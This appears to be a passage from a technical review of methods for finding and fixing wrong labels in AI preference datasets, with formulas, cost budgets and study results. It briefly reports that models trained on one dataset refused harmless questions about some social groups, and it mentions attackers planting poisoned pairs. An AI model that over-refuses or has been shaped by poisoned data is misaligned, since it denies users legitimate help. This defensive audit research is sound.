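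Reviewer taste could also have raised the precision in the length survey. The ranking tends to pick pairs whose chosen response is long, so a reviewer who dislikes long answers would dispute many of those labels anyway. Comparing them with a control group of random pairs with equally long chosen responses would show how much taste matters. Min and colleagues used only a plain random sample, so we can't tell whether influence found more errors than sorting by length would have.

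If these rates held throughout the list, a reviewer would need to read about 213 flagged pairs to find 100 wrong labels, compared with about 770 random pairs. For the sycophancy ranking, it would take about 180 flagged pairs or 300 random ones. But precision has to fall eventually. At an error rate of 13%, the 15,000 pairs contain about 1,950 wrong labels, and the top 100 flagged pairs include only 47 of them, or 2.4%.

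### From the top of the list to the whole dataset

Three numbers determine a detector's precision: the share p of examples that are bad, the recall t, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of good examples that the detector flags:

precision = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Precision is the share of the dataset that is both bad and flagged, divided by the share that is flagged. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset of 1,000 pairs are wrong, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong labels and 380 of the 950 correct ones, so its precision is 40 out of 420, or 9.5%. A reviewer would still save time by reading those 420 pairs, because finding 40 wrong labels by reading pairs at random would take about 800. But someone who deleted every flagged pair would lose 380 good pairs to remove 40 bad ones.

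The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)

A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by t/f. This factor is about 6 for the top 100 pairs in the length survey, if ties count as not wrong. On a cleaner dataset where 3% of labels are wrong, the same factor would give a precision of about 15% rather than 47%.

An auditor also learns little about the rest of the ranking from high precision at the top. A score that put 47 wrong labels in the top 100 but ordered the other 14,900 pairs at random would match the survey result exactly and have an AUC of 0.51. To judge the whole ranking, an auditor needs to know where all the bad labels are, which is why researchers flip labels on purpose.

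The influence score did much better than this on the flipped labels described earlier, but its precision was still low. The table gives the average precision that Min and colleagues report, and the precision at 80% recall, calculated from their false-positive rates with the formula.

| Score | Average precision, length flips | Precision at 80% recall, length flips | Precision at 80% recall, sycophancy flips |
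|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 23.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Confidence | 9.4% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Entropy | 7.9% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Random selection | 6.6% | 6.6% | 4.2% |

The false-positive rates are more useful for planning than these precision figures because some of the unflipped labels are also wrong. If 13% of labels were wrong, and influence separated real errors as well as it separated length flips, an auditor using influence scores would have to read about 5,900 of the 15,000 pairs to find 80% of the errors, at a precision of 26%. Using confidence, the auditor would have to read about 9,900 pairs, and with random selection 12,000. Influence scores would therefore save about half the reading for an auditor who wants most of the errors, less than the nearly three quarters that the top of the list suggests.

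### How reliable are the reviewers?

Measuring precision by hand means treating the reviewers' verdicts as the truth, but reviewers can disagree. Two people comparing the same pair of responses agree about 63% of the time when a tie counts as a third answer, and about 81% when neither calls a tie, so much of the disagreement is about whether one response is better at all. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, quotes these rates from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 work on AI judges. The corresponding disagreement rates match the 19–37% noise rate mentioned earlier for human labellers on MT-Bench.

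Agreement can be lower when the question is subtler. In Min and colleagues' experiment, two researchers rated 100 responses for sycophancy, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Random mistakes by reviewers make a detector look worse than it is. Leave out the ties in the length survey, and suppose the reviewers pick the wrong response in 10% of all pairs, flagged or not. If a share q of the labels is really wrong, the share they dispute is:

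0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

The reviewers disputed 16% of the random labels and 55% of the flagged ones, so q, the share that are actually mislabeled, would be about 7% and 57%. Flagged pairs would then be about eight times as likely as random ones to be mislabeled, compared with 3.5 times in the raw counts. A taste that the reviewers share with the validation set has the opposite effect, making the raw ratio too high.

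People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score a model's responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 cases. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. Choices between two responses may be more stable, because someone whose scores drift can still rank the responses the same way.

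When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is not an error rate, because removing those annotators also left a stricter panel. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The inconsistency measure may itself favour strict annotators, since someone who rates almost everything above 90 can rarely give two similar prompts ratings 15 points apart. The team leaves open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

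Their result does show that a majority verdict can depend on who is on the panel. Annotators' backgrounds and personalities explained little of the inconsistency, so an auditor can't easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few items instead. In a preference audit, this could mean showing reviewers some pairs twice, with the response order swapped.

Repeated items would not reveal an error shared by all the reviewers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, for example towards more emotionally intense reassurance. Annotators would then agree with each other, and reviewers working under the same conditions would confirm their labels. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.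 Public datasets rarely record annotators' workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so an auditor usually can't check for this.

### Faults that only reading reveals

Even perfect reviewers would miss some faults if they only asked whether each label should be reversed. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, asked a different question about the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH. They read about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of two, a tenth of the total, and judged each one by itself:

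- In 11.8%, the response was acceptable. The model refused a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it.
- In 44.5%, the response was harmless only because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, the response was harmful, and the crowdworker had chosen it because the alternative was worse.

Many of these labels are correct. In one pair, a user claiming to be a detective asks about framing a homeless man for murder. Both responses are bad. The chosen one asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead, and the rejected one proposes also accusing the man of an earlier killing. A careful reviewer might keep the label, and a reward model might learn it easily, so neither a hand check for wrong labels nor a low-confidence flag would catch the pair.

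Most of these conversations had only one annotator. When the team annotated 400 of them a second time, the totals for each category barely changed, but the two sets of labels agreed on only roughly 70% of conversations (kappa 0.50). The percentages are therefore more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

Reading the data also showed a problem with the instructions. Anthropic had deliberately left harm undefined to encourage variety, and workers' requests ranged from questions about violent crimes to asking what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each request was, so training gives them equal weight.

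*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that even with detailed written definitions, annotators often reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. Margin-based scores could miss a misreading that many annotators share, as they could miss other systematic errors.

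A score can rank only the examples that a dataset contains, so it can't flag missing ones. Chehbouni and colleagues counted how often 50 words for social groups appeared in a dataset's prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness prompts. They report that models trained on the dataset refused harmless questions about some groups more than others. The remedy would be to collect the missing ordinary questions about those groups.

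### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read every pair, but how well they match human judgments depends on the task. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs from Arena, excluding ties and longer conversations. The model agreed with the visitors' votes on 68% of the pairs and disagreed on about 49,600.

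The agreement rate alone can't tell an auditor how many of those votes are wrong. Suppose the visitors and the model err independently:

| Wrong votes | Model's accuracy | Agreement | Precision of flagging every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 68% | 23% |

Both cases fit the result, and people would have to reread a sample to tell which is true. Some evidence suggests that not all the disagreements are corrections. Driss and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 110,000 of Gemini's labels predicted test-set preferences less well than one trained on 45,000 of the votes.

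A single visitor's vote is also a noisy target. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) studied conversations with people who have dementia. A model's preference matched the majority of three human raters in 81.3% of 400 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.64. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied advertisements in chatbot responses. A majority vote of eight models matched the human label only about 48–50% of the time, where random guessing would match about a third of the time because ties were a third option. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did better than that vote.

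Models can agree with each other without being right. Pairs of AI judges in *MindTailor* agreed on 82–91% of comparisons in which neither called a tie. If they make similar mistakes, a second model adds little to the first. *Improving Labeling Consistency* compared three frontier models with three human annotators on 392 conversations. For harassment, the models were not unanimous on about 15 conversations (37.9 per 1,000) and the humans on about 17 (43.4 per 1,000), too small a difference to show that the models were more consistent.

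*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check how responses were ranked in several public datasets, and found fewer apparent inconsistencies in pairs of computer programs. A missing feature or a syntax error is easier for people and models to spot than a difference in helpfulness.

An auditor can test a model reviewer before relying on it. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a procedure for data with at least three human labels per item:

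1. Draw a random sample of items, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's.
3. Compare the agreement within the all-human groups with the agreement within the mixed groups.
4. Repeat this many times, and accept the model if it is statistically clear that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least fair (0.2 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect), because otherwise there is little shared judgment for a model to match. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority group of annotators, so passing doesn't make it a good judge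 of minority preferences.

Checking by hand now often involves models. Liu and colleagues let their annotators use search engines and language models, and had models check pairs with objective answers before people read them. They found many pairs extremely ambiguous and discarded those an annotator couldn't decide. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a precision figure based only on the remaining pairs would not apply to a dataset full of near-ties.

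### The measurements side by side

The table collects the main measurements from this and earlier sections. Parentheses give the result of random selection where known, and a dash means there seems to be no published figure. The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets, the faults and the share of bad examples all differ.

| Method | Fault sought | Data | Who or what identified the bad examples | Result |
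|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, short validation responses | Wrong labels linked to length | Anthropic-HH, original labels | Four people | Precision 47% in the top 100 (13%) |
| Influence, less sycophantic validation responses | Wrong labels linked to sycophancy | Anthropic-HH, original labels | Four people | Precision 55% in the top 100 (33%) |
| Influence | Flips towards longer responses | Anthropic-HH | Known flips | AUC 0.800, average precision 23.7% (6.6%) |
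| Influence | Flips towards sycophancy | Anthropic-HH | Known flips | AUC 0.711, average precision 12.1% (4.2%) |
| Confidence of the final model | Flips towards longer responses | Anthropic-HH | Known flips | AUC 0.616, average precision 9.4% (6.6%) |
| Confidence of the final model | Flips towards sycophancy | Anthropic-HH | Known flips | AUC 0.585, average precision 6.4% (4.2%) |
| Loss of the final model | Flipped labels | Preference pairs, 40% flipped | Known flips | Precision 78% in the top 40% (40%) |
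| Mean margin of ten reward models | Wrong labels | Anthropic-HH, original labels | GPT-4 | GPT-4 disputed 83.6% of the lowest 500 |
| Margin of a reward model trained on clean data | Planted examples | Image preferences | Known plants | AUC 0.670, precision 1.8% at 5% false alarms (2%) |
| Confidence across checkpoints | Wrong or ambiguous labels | WinoGrande, not preference data | Two authors | 67% of flagged, 13% of unflagged |
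| Confidence across checkpoints | Wrong labels | Preference pairs | — | — |
| Forgetting counts | Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 images, not preference data | Known flips | AUC 0.580 |
| Forgetting counts | Any fault | Preference pairs | — | — |
| Held-out loss | Wrong labels | Preference pairs | — | — |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong votes | Arena | — | Disagreed with 32% of votes, precision unknown |

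## What does an audit cost as the dataset grows?

Computing the scores for an audit costs very little compared with paying people to read the pairs. For 100,000 preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, most of the scores take between a few hours and a few days on one GPU. At typical rental prices, that costs about as much as having two people read a few dozen pairs. Computing and reading costs both grow in proportion to the dataset, except that the random sample for estimating how many errors remain can stay the same size.

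### Margins and held-out loss

A convenient unit of compute is the forward pass, in which the model processes both responses in a pair without updating its weights. Training on the pair takes about three times as much compute, because it also requires computing the gradients, which takes roughly as much as two forward passes.

Training already computes every pair's margin, so logging it takes only storage, about 12 MB for a million pairs over three epochs. But a single epoch gives only one reading per pair, and under DPO the earliest readings are all close to zero, so the auditor has to save checkpoints and run the whole dataset through each one, with one forward pass per pair. DPO margins also require probabilities from the frozen reference model, which the auditor can compute once and reuse.

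Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs through two 8-billion-parameter Llama models in 2 hours and 14 minutes on one H100 data-centre GPU. At that speed, running 100,000 pairs through one model would take about 2.3 hours.

Measuring held-out loss takes more compute because it requires extra training. Gao, Li and colleagues train six reference models, each on half the data, which adds up to three epochs, and then score every pair three times. The total compute is equivalent to 12 forward passes per pair, four times that of the one-epoch DPO run that follows. A single random split with two reference models would take a third as much. Gao, Li and colleagues found that more reference models improved the final model's win rate, and settled on six as a compromise.

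| Score | Forward passes per pair | Estimated time for 100,000 pairs, 8B model, one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margins logged during training | 0 | None |
| Margins at one saved checkpoint | 1 | 2.3 hours |
| Held-out loss, one random split | 4 | 9 hours |
| Held-out loss, three random splits | 12 | 27 hours |
| Ensemble of ten reward models, one epoch each | 40 | 91 hours |

Each of these jobs takes ten times as long for a million pairs. The work divides easily between GPUs, so eight would finish the 27-hour job in under four hours.

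### Gradients for influence scores

An influence score requires a gradient for every pair, and storing the gradients can be harder than computing them. With LoRA, one gradient in Min and colleagues' reward model takes up 160 MB. DataInf avoids storing the gradients by computing them twice. Min and colleagues compute each one once and compress it to 256 KB. They timed both methods on up to 100,000 pairs with 1,000 validation pairs. The last column assumes that time and storage grow in proportion to the dataset:

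| | 100,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf, total time | 28.8 hours | 288 hours |
| Compressed gradients, computing them | 11.1 hours | 111 hours |
| Compressed gradients, scoring | 92 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Storage for full gradients | 16 TB | 160 TB |
| Storage for compressed gradients | 26 GB | 256 GB |

The compressed gradients save even more time when an auditor looks for several faults. If the auditor searches for labels that favour long responses and then for sycophancy, DataInf would have to compute every gradient again for the second search. With stored gradients, the auditor only has to compute gradients for the new validation pairs, which takes about seven minutes for 1,000 pairs, and scoring takes another 92 seconds. The stored gradients apply to only one checkpoint, though, so adding up influence over four checkpoints would take about 44 hours and 102 GB.

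At larger scales, reading the stored gradients from disk becomes the main delay. *LoRIF* (2026) calculates reusable influence scores for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Loading takes about 96% of its query time. Its more compact format uses 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier method, at comparable quality.

Recent tools avoid a separate pass over the data by saving gradients during training. For each layer, training already computes the two quantities that determine an example's gradient: the layer's inputs and the gradients with respect to its outputs. Ordinary software combines these over a whole batch and then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead compresses and keeps them for each example. This made LoRA training 2.6% slower for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% slower for a 6.9-billion-parameter one, compared with 10.7%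 and 27.0% for the best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. The timing runs for the 1-billion-parameter model used 128-token texts, which are much shorter than most preference pairs.

A lower-overhead version of Traceprop saves gradients only from the model's last block of layers. It slows training by about 1% or less and stores 2 KB per example. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that influence can be spread across all of a model's layers, so scores based on the last block may be misleading.

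*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the calculation by choosing how to represent each gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries, while its two ingredients together have only 4.2 million for a text of 512 tokens. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The ingredients are also slow to compare when texts are long, because every token in one text has to be matched with every token in the other. The software estimates the resources each option would use and picks the one that uses fewer. On average it processed examples 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. It also works with existing training code, including TRL, a popular library for DPO.

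Even with faster gradients, simpler scores may work as well as influence. In Nautiyal's tests, gradient attribution detected mislabeled and planted examples no better than the length of each example's gradient or the similarity of internal representations. For a preference pair, the gradient's length depends heavily on the margin, which takes almost no compute to log. An auditor looking for scattered mistakes can therefore start with margins and save influence for a suspected bias, where it did better than confidence.

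### A substitute that needs only forward passes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' combined substitute for influence uses the implicit reward margin and the loss difference, which is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. If the second model were one small gradient step away from the current one, with learning rate η, then to a first approximation:

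loss difference = ℓ(z, θ) − ℓ(z, θ − ηv) ≈ η(v · g)

This is the influence score with the identity matrix, multiplied by −η, so a low loss difference indicates a harmful pair. Suppose a pair's loss is 0.60 under the current model and 0.90 under the one trained on the validation set. The loss difference is −0.30, so training on the validation pairs made the model fit this label worse. In practice, training the second model takes many steps, so the approximation is loose.

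The selection rule discards pairs with extreme values of either measure and keeps the rest, which was 64% of the data for the 8-billion-parameter models. On 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, computing the substitute took about 5 minutes. Computing influence took about 10 hours, including nearly 4 hours for the gradients of 3,000 validation pairs.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the substitute. Computing influence took 4.35 seconds per training pair, about 140 times as long as a forward pass, although a gradient should take only about three times as long as a forward pass. The rest of the time was probably spent handling very large gradients one at a time. Min and colleagues needed only 0.4 seconds per pair with a model about eight times as large, partly because LoRA's gradients are smaller. The 5 minutes also exclude training the two models. One is the current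 model after a short warm-up, which an auditor can take from a checkpoint of a run that happens anyway. The other has to be trained on the validation set, which in the main experiments was a quarter of the size of the training set.

To measure how well the substitute matches influence, the team divided the number of pairs that both methods selected by the size of the smaller selection. After one epoch, this overlap was 0.78 for a small Qwen model and 0.77 for the Llama model, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either measure alone. After five epochs, it fell to 0.67 for both models. The overlap expected between two random selections equals the larger selection's share of the data. If that share was 64%, as in the main experiments, chance alone would give 0.64, so 0.67 is hardly better. In the Llama model, the correlation between the implicit margin and influence dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch.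 An auditor should therefore calculate the substitute early in training.

The overlap also concerns the pairs each method would keep, whereas an auditor cares more about the most harmful pairs. Two methods can agree on most of the middle of a ranking and still disagree about which pairs are most harmful.

### Scoring with a smaller model

A smaller model computes every score faster, though the speedup is not always proportional to the reduction in size. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' timings, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model processed about 33 pairs per second and the 8-billion-parameter one about 12. The smaller model was less than three times as fast, possibly because it did not fully use the GPU.

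The scores carry over only partly to a larger model. Gao, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ordered by difficulty, as measured by 3-billion-parameter reference models. This ordering helped moderately, but slightly less than one based on the 7-billion-parameter model's own held-out losses. Selections overlap more within a model family, so a smaller model from the same family is probably the best substitute for the larger one.

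These results are about choosing training data, not finding wrong labels. A small model should be able to find many of the obvious mistakes, but it will also flag correct labels that depend on knowledge it lacks. Scoring every pair with the small model and then rescoring the most suspicious fifth with the large one can reduce these false alarms. For 100,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, this would save about an hour compared with scoring every pair with the large model. The saving matters more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

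### The price of reading

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10. He puts the cost of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than 1 cent.

The time a person takes to check a pair varies with its length and subject. At an assumed 4 minutes per pair and $30 per hour, one reading costs $2. Reviewers often disagree, so it makes sense for two people to read each pair, which costs $4. Pairs that contain long programs or medical advice could easily cost ten times as much.

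The cost of having a language model review a pair depends mainly on how much the model writes. Suppose using a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Reading a 1,500-token pair and writing a 200-token verdict costs half a cent. Asking again with the responses in the opposite order, to guard against a preference for whichever comes first, brings the total to 1 cent. If the model writes 2,000 tokens each time, including its reasoning, the two readings cost 4.6 cents.

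At these prices, having two people read every pair would cost $400,000 for 100,000 pairs and $4 million for a million. Having a language model write a short verdict on every pair would cost $1,000 and $10,000, respectively.

### A worked budget

This budget is for an 8-billion-parameter model and uses the speeds and reading costs above. It assumes a GPU costs $3 per hour and includes a week of an engineer's time.

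| Step | 100,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margins for every pair at three checkpoints | $20 (7 GPU-hours) | $210 (69 GPU-hours) |
| Influence scores for a fifth of the pairs | $7 (2 GPU-hours) | $70 (22 GPU-hours) |
| Engineer, 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Two people read the most suspicious 1% | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Two people read 500 random pairs from the rest | $2,000 | $2,000 |
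| Total | About $10,000 | About $46,000 |

GPU time makes up less than 1% of either total, so even tripling the assumed rental price would barely change them. Reading makes up 60% of the smaller budget and 91% of the larger one.

Half of the pairs chosen for influence scoring could be those with the lowest margins, and the other half a random selection from the rest, because choosing by low margin alone could leave out labels that follow a consistent bias. Scoring every pair would add only about $27 to the smaller budget and $270 to the larger one, so using a subset makes sense mainly for much larger models.

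Reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how many wrong labels the audit has missed. Suppose that 40% of the 1,000 most suspicious pairs in the smaller dataset are mislabeled, slightly less than in Min and colleagues' survey. The reviewers find 400 wrong labels, at $10 each. If they also find 60 wrong labels among the 500 random pairs, the error rate in the remaining 99,000 pairs is about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 15%. That is about 12,000 wrong labels, so the 400 found among the suspicious pairs are only about 3% of the total.

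Finding most of the errors would cost far more. By the earlier estimate for influence scores, people would have to read about 39% of the dataset to find 80% of the wrong labels, which would cost about $157,000 for 100,000 pairs and $1.57 million for a million. A cheaper rule is to read down the list in blocks of 100 and stop when a block contains no more errors than you would expect from the random sample.

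The sample can stay at 500 pairs as the dataset grows because the width of the interval depends almost entirely on sample size. But 500 pairs are too few to rule out a rare fault. If an attacker planted 0.5% of the pairs, the sample would contain none of them 8% of the time. At 0.1%, it would contain none 61% of the time.

The best time to check a sample is while people are still labelling the data, because the buyer can then correct the instructions for later batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and says buyers should expect to throw out more of the early batches. Checking 500 random pairs from each delivery would cost $12,000 in total, or 2.4% of the contract.

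If a language model labels the dataset at less than 1 cent per label, 100,000 labels cost under $1,000, about a tenth of the audit in the table. Relabelling everything with a second model would be cheaper than having people read the suspicious pairs. But the two models may make the same mistakes, so it would still be worth paying people $2,000 to check the random sample.

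## Does deleting, flipping or reweighting flagged examples improve the model?

Deleting flagged pairs has raised benchmark scores in several studies, in one case by 16 percentage points. Most of these gains probably come from leaving out pairs that the model learns little from, not from removing wrong labels. Flipping labels and reweighting pairs can also help, but both methods depend on trusted examples of what the developer wants. Researchers have mostly tested both methods on data similar to those examples.

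### Why random errors do limited damage

One objection to auditing is that a few wrong labels may not matter. The reward models that Shen and colleagues trained in 2024 stayed fairly accurate until 30–40% of the labels were randomly swapped. The swaps mainly made the models less certain.

The preference loss explains both results. Randomly swapping a share p of the labels has the same effect on the loss as a minority preference of that size, so the loss is smallest when σ(m) = 1 − p. When p is 0.3, the margin that minimizes the loss is 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of 0.70. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so with enough data the model still picks the better response until p reaches 0.5. On UltraFeedback, swapping 30% of the labels also corrected some of the model's overconfidence, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies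 from 0.183 to 0.086.

The accuracy figures are percentages of each model's peak accuracy, which makes the models look more robust than they were, because random guessing is already right half the time. Llama 2 7B kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy on Anthropic-HH. If its peak was 70%, for example, its accuracy fell to about 55%, while random guessing would score 50%, or about 71% of that peak.

Random swaps also pull all margins towards zero without favouring any kind of response, so these results don't cover systematic faults. When Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of labels towards longer responses, the reward model's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 49.9% on validation pairs whose better response was short. On pairs whose better response was long, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.9%. An average of the two would show a drop of only about three points.

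### What each study measured

| Study | Action | Who labelled the training data | Evaluator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Delete the hardest half | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate up 16.4 points (Mistral) and 9.8 points (Llama) |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Delete pairs with extreme scores | GPT-4 | GLM-4-Plus or Qwen3-32B | Win rate up about 9 points on average |
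| Min and colleagues | Flip the most harmful labels | Crowdworkers, plus deliberate flips | Crowdworkers' labels on validation pairs | Better on pairs like those that guided the flips, worse on the opposite kind |
| *SAFER* | Delete 4% by internal features | People and models | Reference labels in RewardBench | Safety accuracy up 1.9 and 1.6 points |
| Driss and colleagues | Learn a weight for each pair | Website visitors | Labels from qualified people or automatic checks | Loss on science and coding pairs down 15% |

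### Deleting pairs

Selective DPO (Gao, Li and colleagues) deletes the half of UltraFeedback with the highest held-out loss and trains on the rest from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. The paper reports these gains as 9–16%.

Part of the improvement comes from longer responses, which the paper acknowledges. Adjusted for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. The team chose the 50% cutoff after looking at win rates on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, though with a different judge, so the cutoff may suit that test unusually well. But scores also rose on Arena-Hard, a separate set of 500 difficult prompts, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

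None of this shows that Selective DPO removed bad labels. If about 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong, as Pan and colleagues estimate, at least 88% of the deleted pairs had correct labels. The small gain from flipping only the labels that didn't match a reward model's ranking also suggests that training went better on easier data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13.58%, or about 9 percentage points, from their loss-difference method, which keeps 52–64% of UltraFeedback. Their win rates are also measured against the same model before preference training, not against GPT-4 Turbo, so the figure is not comparable with the one for Selective DPO. The judges came from different developers than the labeller, so a bias shared by judges and labeller is less likely to explain the gain.

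The AlpacaEval results for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model help to separate the possible causes:

| Pairs used for DPO | Share of the data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78.4% |
| Random selection | 64% | 75.9% |
| Selected by GPT-4's rating gaps | 64% | 81.1% |
| Selected by a separate reward model's margins | 64% | 83.8% |
| Selected by loss difference and implicit margin | 64% | 87.1% |
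| Only the pairs that this last method deleted | 36% | 61.2% |

Using less data did not help by itself, since the random selection did worse than the full dataset. The last row suggests that most of the deleted labels were not wrong. A model trained only on the deleted pairs beat its starting point 61% of the time, whereas mostly reversed labels should have made it worse. This evidence is not conclusive because the method deletes pairs from both ends of the ranking, so helpful pairs from one end could offset wrong labels from the other.

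The gains also depend on the validation labels. When the team flipped 40% of them, the Llama model's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 8.7 points to 2.0, and the gain for a Qwen model of similar size shrank from 7.7 points to 4.5. Trusted labels therefore account for much of the benefit, but they could be helping the method find pairs that suit the model as well as pairs with correct labels. Huang and colleagues' margin score, which needs no validation set, did about as well on the Qwen model (71.1% against 71.5%).

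The approximation takes less compute and did not seem to reduce final quality. On a 410-million-parameter model, selecting pairs with the original influence calculation gave a win rate of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for the approximation and 73.5% for the full dataset.

### Flipping labels

Min and colleagues also tested whether reversing harmful labels repairs a reward model. They started from the datasets with added length or sycophancy flips, reversed the labels with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained. The number of reversals was 50%, 100% or 150% of the number of added flips. These are the results for sycophancy:

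| Training labels | Accuracy when the chosen response is less sycophantic (171 pairs) | Accuracy when it is more sycophantic (150 pairs) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added flips | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Then 2.09% reversed | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Then 4.17% reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Then 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels, no added flips | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

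The largest set of reversals gave better results than the original labels. The researchers suggest that the reversals also corrected biased labels already in Anthropic-HH, which is plausible, since reviewers disputed 55 of the 100 most harmful original labels. But the 171 pairs in the first column also guided the influence scores, so an improvement on those pairs is close to guaranteed. The model trained with the reversals got 16 more of them right than the model trained on the original labels, but 9 more of the other pairs wrong.

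The length results show how misleading such a test can be. Reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% where the chosen response was the shorter one, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% where the chosen response was the longer one. The retrained model therefore favoured the shorter response at nearly the same rate whether people had chosen it (64%) or rejected it (62%). Its average accuracy over the two groups was 51%, about the same as guessing.

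Flipping also needs much more precise flags than deleting. It reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, whereas deleting helps whenever the flagged pairs are wrong more often than the rest. To catch 80% of the added sycophancy flips, an auditor would have to flag about half the dataset. Deleting those pairs would cut the share of added flips from 4.2% to 1.7%. Flipping them would leave about half of the labels opposite to the originals.

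### Deleting pairs by internal features

*SAFER* selects pairs using a reward model's internal representations rather than its training dynamics. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find 32 safety-related features, such as one for harmful or discriminatory content. It then scores each pair by how much safer the chosen response looks than the rejected one on these features, and deletes the lowest-scoring pairs.

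The training data contained about 102,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The test was RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the reference response.

| Removed from training | Safety accuracy, 1B model | Safety accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.30% | 94.86% |
| 4% at random | 92.97% | 94.32% |
| 4% by reward margin | 92.84% | 94.46% |
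| 4% by safety features | 94.20% | 96.46% |
| 10% by safety features | 93.42% | 95.76% |

The features worked better than the margin, which did no better than random deletion at this level. This fits the idea that margins miss faults that follow a rule. The gains are small, though, since 1.9 points is only about 14 of the 740 pairs in RewardBench's safety section, and the smaller model's score varied between 91.2% and 93.0% under random deletion alone.

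The experiment also doesn't show how many of the roughly 4,100 deleted pairs had wrong labels, because nobody reread them. Some may have been correctly labeled pairs in which the better response discussed a dangerous subject. The method selected pairs by safety and the test measured safety, so the model could have improved because the remaining data taught one consistent rule.

### Reweighting pairs

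Deleting a pair amounts to giving it a weight of zero in the training loss. Driss and colleagues (October 2026) instead learn a weight for every pair, using a small target set with trusted labels:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model.
2. Measure the loss on the target set, and calculate how it would change if each pair's weight changed slightly. This calculation works back through the training steps, like Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC.
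3. Lower the weights of pairs that increase the target loss, raise the weights of those that reduce it, and repeat.

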